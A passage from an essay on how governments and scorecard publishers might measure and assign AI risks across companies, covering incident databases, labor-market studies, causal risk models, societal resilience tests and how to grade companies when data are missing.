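A carbon budget is possible because emissions from different companies can be added up in tonnes, and because governments have agreed on a temperature goal. Few AI risks have a comparable shared unit or agreed goal.

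| AI harm | Does it add up across companies? | Is there an agreed limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions from data centers | Yes, in tonnes | Yes, through the global temperature goal |
| AI-assisted attacks | Sometimes, as probabilities | No |
| Disempowering conversations | Yes, as a count, though some are worse than others | No |
| Lost jobs | Partly, since a tool may also create jobs elsewhere | No |
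| Concentration of power | No | No |
| Uniformity of information | No | No |

If ten developers each had an independent 0.1% chance a year of enabling a biological attack, the combined chance would be about 1%. A government could then set a limit on the combined chance and divide it among them. But nobody knows the real probabilities, and adding them might also be wrong, because an attacker who could use any of ten models may need only the one with the weakest safeguards.

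Companies can't all reduce their market shares by 4%, because market shares always total 100%. The uniformity of advice across a market also isn't the sum of each company's uniformity. Suppose two chatbots each recommend a single novel to everyone. All their users get the same advice if both recommend the same novel, but not if they recommend different ones. Each company's own answers are equally uniform in both cases, so dividing responsibility for the overall uniformity between them would make little sense.

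The computing power used in training can be added up across models, and the EU and California both use it to decide which models their laws cover. But it is a poor basis for a budget because no known total separates a safe world from a dangerous one.

### Monitoring workers and users

Governments can track a harm even if they can't tell how much of it each company caused. But in the *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio and colleagues write that researchers find it hard to study or forecast AI's effects on education, work, equality and political radicalization.

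Two studies of AI's effect on jobs show why regularly collected data are useful and why they may not settle the question. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed occupations. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to government records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours.

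Both could be right, since they cover different countries and a company may stop hiring beginners without changing anything for its current staff. Even the American decline might have other causes, such as companies having hired too many programmers a few years earlier.

AI companies have data that governments lack. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, tracks what people use Claude for. Bengio and colleagues cite it as an example of usage monitoring, but warn that it is difficult to infer real effects from usage data and to protect users' privacy. If millions of people ask a chatbot to write code, the records may not show whether they are learning to program or losing the skill.

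A gradual release would help separate AI's effects from other causes. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing AI's effects on mental health in real-world trials, with a cautious rollout in stages, as in clinical trials. A company could release a new companion chatbot in some regions six months before others, and researchers could compare users' well-being. Companies would have a commercial reason to object, since a rival could reach the remaining regions first.

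Monitoring also has to start early, because a survey of reading skills that begins in 2030 can't show how well people read in 2020. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Collecting data is one of the few early steps that governments could easily reverse.

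### Incident databases

An incident database collects reports of harm from many companies, so it can reveal a pattern that no single company would notice. Bengio and colleagues compare this to aircraft manufacturers pooling accident data.

The AI versions are much less complete. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity and risk. They worried that incident data are biased because companies publicize their successes and not their failures. Incident reports may also omit which AI tool the person used or how much it contributed. Databases of software flaws usually don't record AI's role even when another source has confirmed it.

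A rising count is therefore hard to interpret. If a database receives 100 reports one year and 200 the next, AI may have caused more harm, or more people may have heard of the database. Even for harms with a clear local trace, such as AI-assisted scams and fake sexual images, Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

The workshop participants suggested an independent organization to receive reports, like the aviation reporting system that NASA runs because airlines hesitated to share information directly with their regulator. They also suggested legal protection for companies that report in good faith. Both would probably increase reporting, but neither would do much to reveal slow harms, such as a doctor gradually getting worse at finding tumors. Such a decline includes no single event that someone could report on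 the day it happens, as a pilot can with a near miss.

### Causal risk models

A causal risk model tries to connect what an AI model can do to the harm that might follow. In a simple version, the modeler breaks an attack into steps and estimates:

Expected annual harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year at an attack that causes €1 million in damage if it succeeds. The attack has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%, and the expected harm is €12.5 million a year. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the overall chance rises to 21.6% and the expected harm to €21.6 million.

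But the steps may not be independent, because a criminal who is good at one may be good at all of them. In the extreme case, anyone who completes the first step also completes the others.

| Assumption | Harm without AI | Harm with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | €12.5 million | €21.6 million | €9.1 million |
| The same criminals succeed at every step | €50 million | €60 million | €10 million |

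One assumption changes the total without AI by a factor of four but hardly changes the amount that AI adds. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related, so estimating every relationship may require more data than anyone has. They also warn that extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy.

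One recommendation is to build several models of the whole system and compare them. Two of these models might disagree about total damage but agree about which safeguard would prevent the most. That could be enough for a government choosing which safeguards to fund, but not for a law that banned AI models above a fixed level of risk.

Researchers cannot check models of AI catastrophes against past events, as they can with flood models, because the catastrophes they model have not happened. They can check parts of a model, for instance by giving novice hackers access to an AI and seeing how far they get. Some modelers have used language models in place of scarce human experts. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but note that using AI to estimate the danger of AI is circular.

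The method could help assessors find risks they have omitted, because the modeler has to write down how a capability leads to harm, which can expose a step that nobody has studied. But so far the work mostly covers risks that assessors already test for. Jackson and colleagues limit their paper to cyberattacks, weapons and some forms of loss of control, leaving out job losses and bias. One of the two approaches they compare uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how each event changes the probability of others. A standard network can't contain a loop, but the accounts of gradual disempowerment and accumulative catastrophe depend on harms that reinforce one another.

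### Societal resilience

Governments can also measure how well society would cope with harm from AI. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* makes societal resilience a separate research area because, as Bengio and colleagues write, the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough. The work includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, repairing software flaws faster, teaching people to recognize AI scams and helping institutions recover from disruption.

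This approach largely avoids the problem of attribution. A hospital that can treat patients when its AI tools fail is safer whichever company made the tools. An inspector could switch the tools off for a day and record how many diagnoses the staff missed, though patients would need protection during the test. Repeating the test each year would also provide evidence about whether staff were losing skill.

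Much of this is still proposed work that has yet to produce results. Bengio and colleagues also warn that determined people can get around most methods for monitoring AI use. Resilience may help little against harms such as a slow loss of political influence, which leave nothing to recover from on any particular day.

### Marking a risk as "not assessed"

A scorecard publisher could show what it left out without collecting new data. It would start from a standard list of risks and print "not assessed", with the reason, beside each one it had not examined. Readers could then distinguish an unexamined risk from one where the assessor found little wrong. The Future of Life Institute already lists harms that its benchmarks miss, but labels beside the grades would be harder to overlook.

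The publisher would still have to decide how to calculate the total when a score is missing. Suppose a company scores 80 and 60 out of 100 on two subjects, and nobody has assessed a third. Averaging the two known scores gives 70, which assumes the third score would match that average. Counting the third as zero gives about 47, which penalizes the company for the assessor's omission. The publisher could instead print the full range of possible averages, from about 47 to 80.

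With four unassessed subjects instead of one, the range would run from 23 to 90. A range that wide would show how much the assessors don't know, but it would also make companies harder to rank. The publisher would then have a reason to shorten the list of risks, so someone else should write it.

The EU's new sustainability standards do the opposite. Companies "shall not" report information that isn't material, except in defined circumstances, and they can leave out some commercially sensitive information. This makes reports shorter, but a reader who finds nothing about a subject may not know why.

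### Who would hold the data?

| Measure | Who would hold the data | Who would act | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring workers and users | Statistical agencies, employers and AI companies | Labor, education and health ministries | A company shares only flattering data, or changes how it defines a harmful conversation |
| Incident database | An independent organization | Regulators and developers | Companies don't report, or campaigners send many reports about one company |
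| Causal risk model | Developers, with details shared only with trusted evaluators | Regulators deciding on safeguards or release | The modeler leaves out a scenario or chooses favorable assumptions |
| Resilience exercise | Hospitals, utilities and other institutions | The institutions and the governments that fund them | Managers bring in extra staff for the day |
| "Not assessed" label | The scorecard's publisher | Researchers and the people who fund new tests | A company gets a bad grade replaced with the label by withholding data |

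In most rows, one organization has the data and a different one would act on it. A health ministry can change medical training but can't see doctors' conversations with a chatbot. The AI company that can see them has no authority over training. Jackson and colleagues report that some workshop participants wanted governments to coordinate information sharing, particularly about diffuse risks that are hard to observe directly.

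Causal models are especially easy to game. Any model covers only some of the ways harm could occur, so the workshop participants regarded many estimates as lower bounds. A developer could make its product look safer by leaving out a scenario, and nobody could tell from the total that it was missing. Some participants wanted developers to build the basic models and outsiders to challenge them. They also argued that an organization should not audit a developer after selling it services.

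The participants considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines independent research into one assessment. They noted that governments have pressed that panel towards cautious estimates, and that AI companies would have strong reasons to put the same pressure on the new body.

### Should society-wide measures affect a company's grade?

Even good data on society may be unsuitable for grading a company. Suppose researchers measure the national loss of skill from AI as 100 units, and one company's products cause 10 of them. The company spends heavily and halves its share, so the total falls to 95. If every company were graded on the total, rivals that did nothing would benefit as much as the company that paid.

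The publisher could try to grade each company on its own share of the effect, but that share is hard to determine because people use several AI tools, and schools and employers also affect their skills. If the national estimate could be wrong by 10 units in either direction, nobody could be confident that a fall of five was real. A grade with a decimal point would hide this uncertainty. In the multitask model, the best reward for a measured task also gets smaller as the measurement gets noisier, which is another reason for caution.

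A publisher can avoid most of these problems by printing the national figures beside the company grades. Governments use unemployment figures to set policy without assigning each employer a share of the blame. Readers of an AI scorecard could see, for example, that every company had improved while young workers' skills had declined, without assuming that the lowest-graded company was responsible.

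This arrangement is weak because no company loses anything when the figures get worse. The publisher could instead grade each company on what it controls, such as whether it gives researchers privacy-protected usage data, pays for follow-up studies or releases risky products in stages. Like many ESG ratings, these grades would reward policies more than outcomes, so the publisher would still need the national figures to check whether the policies were working.
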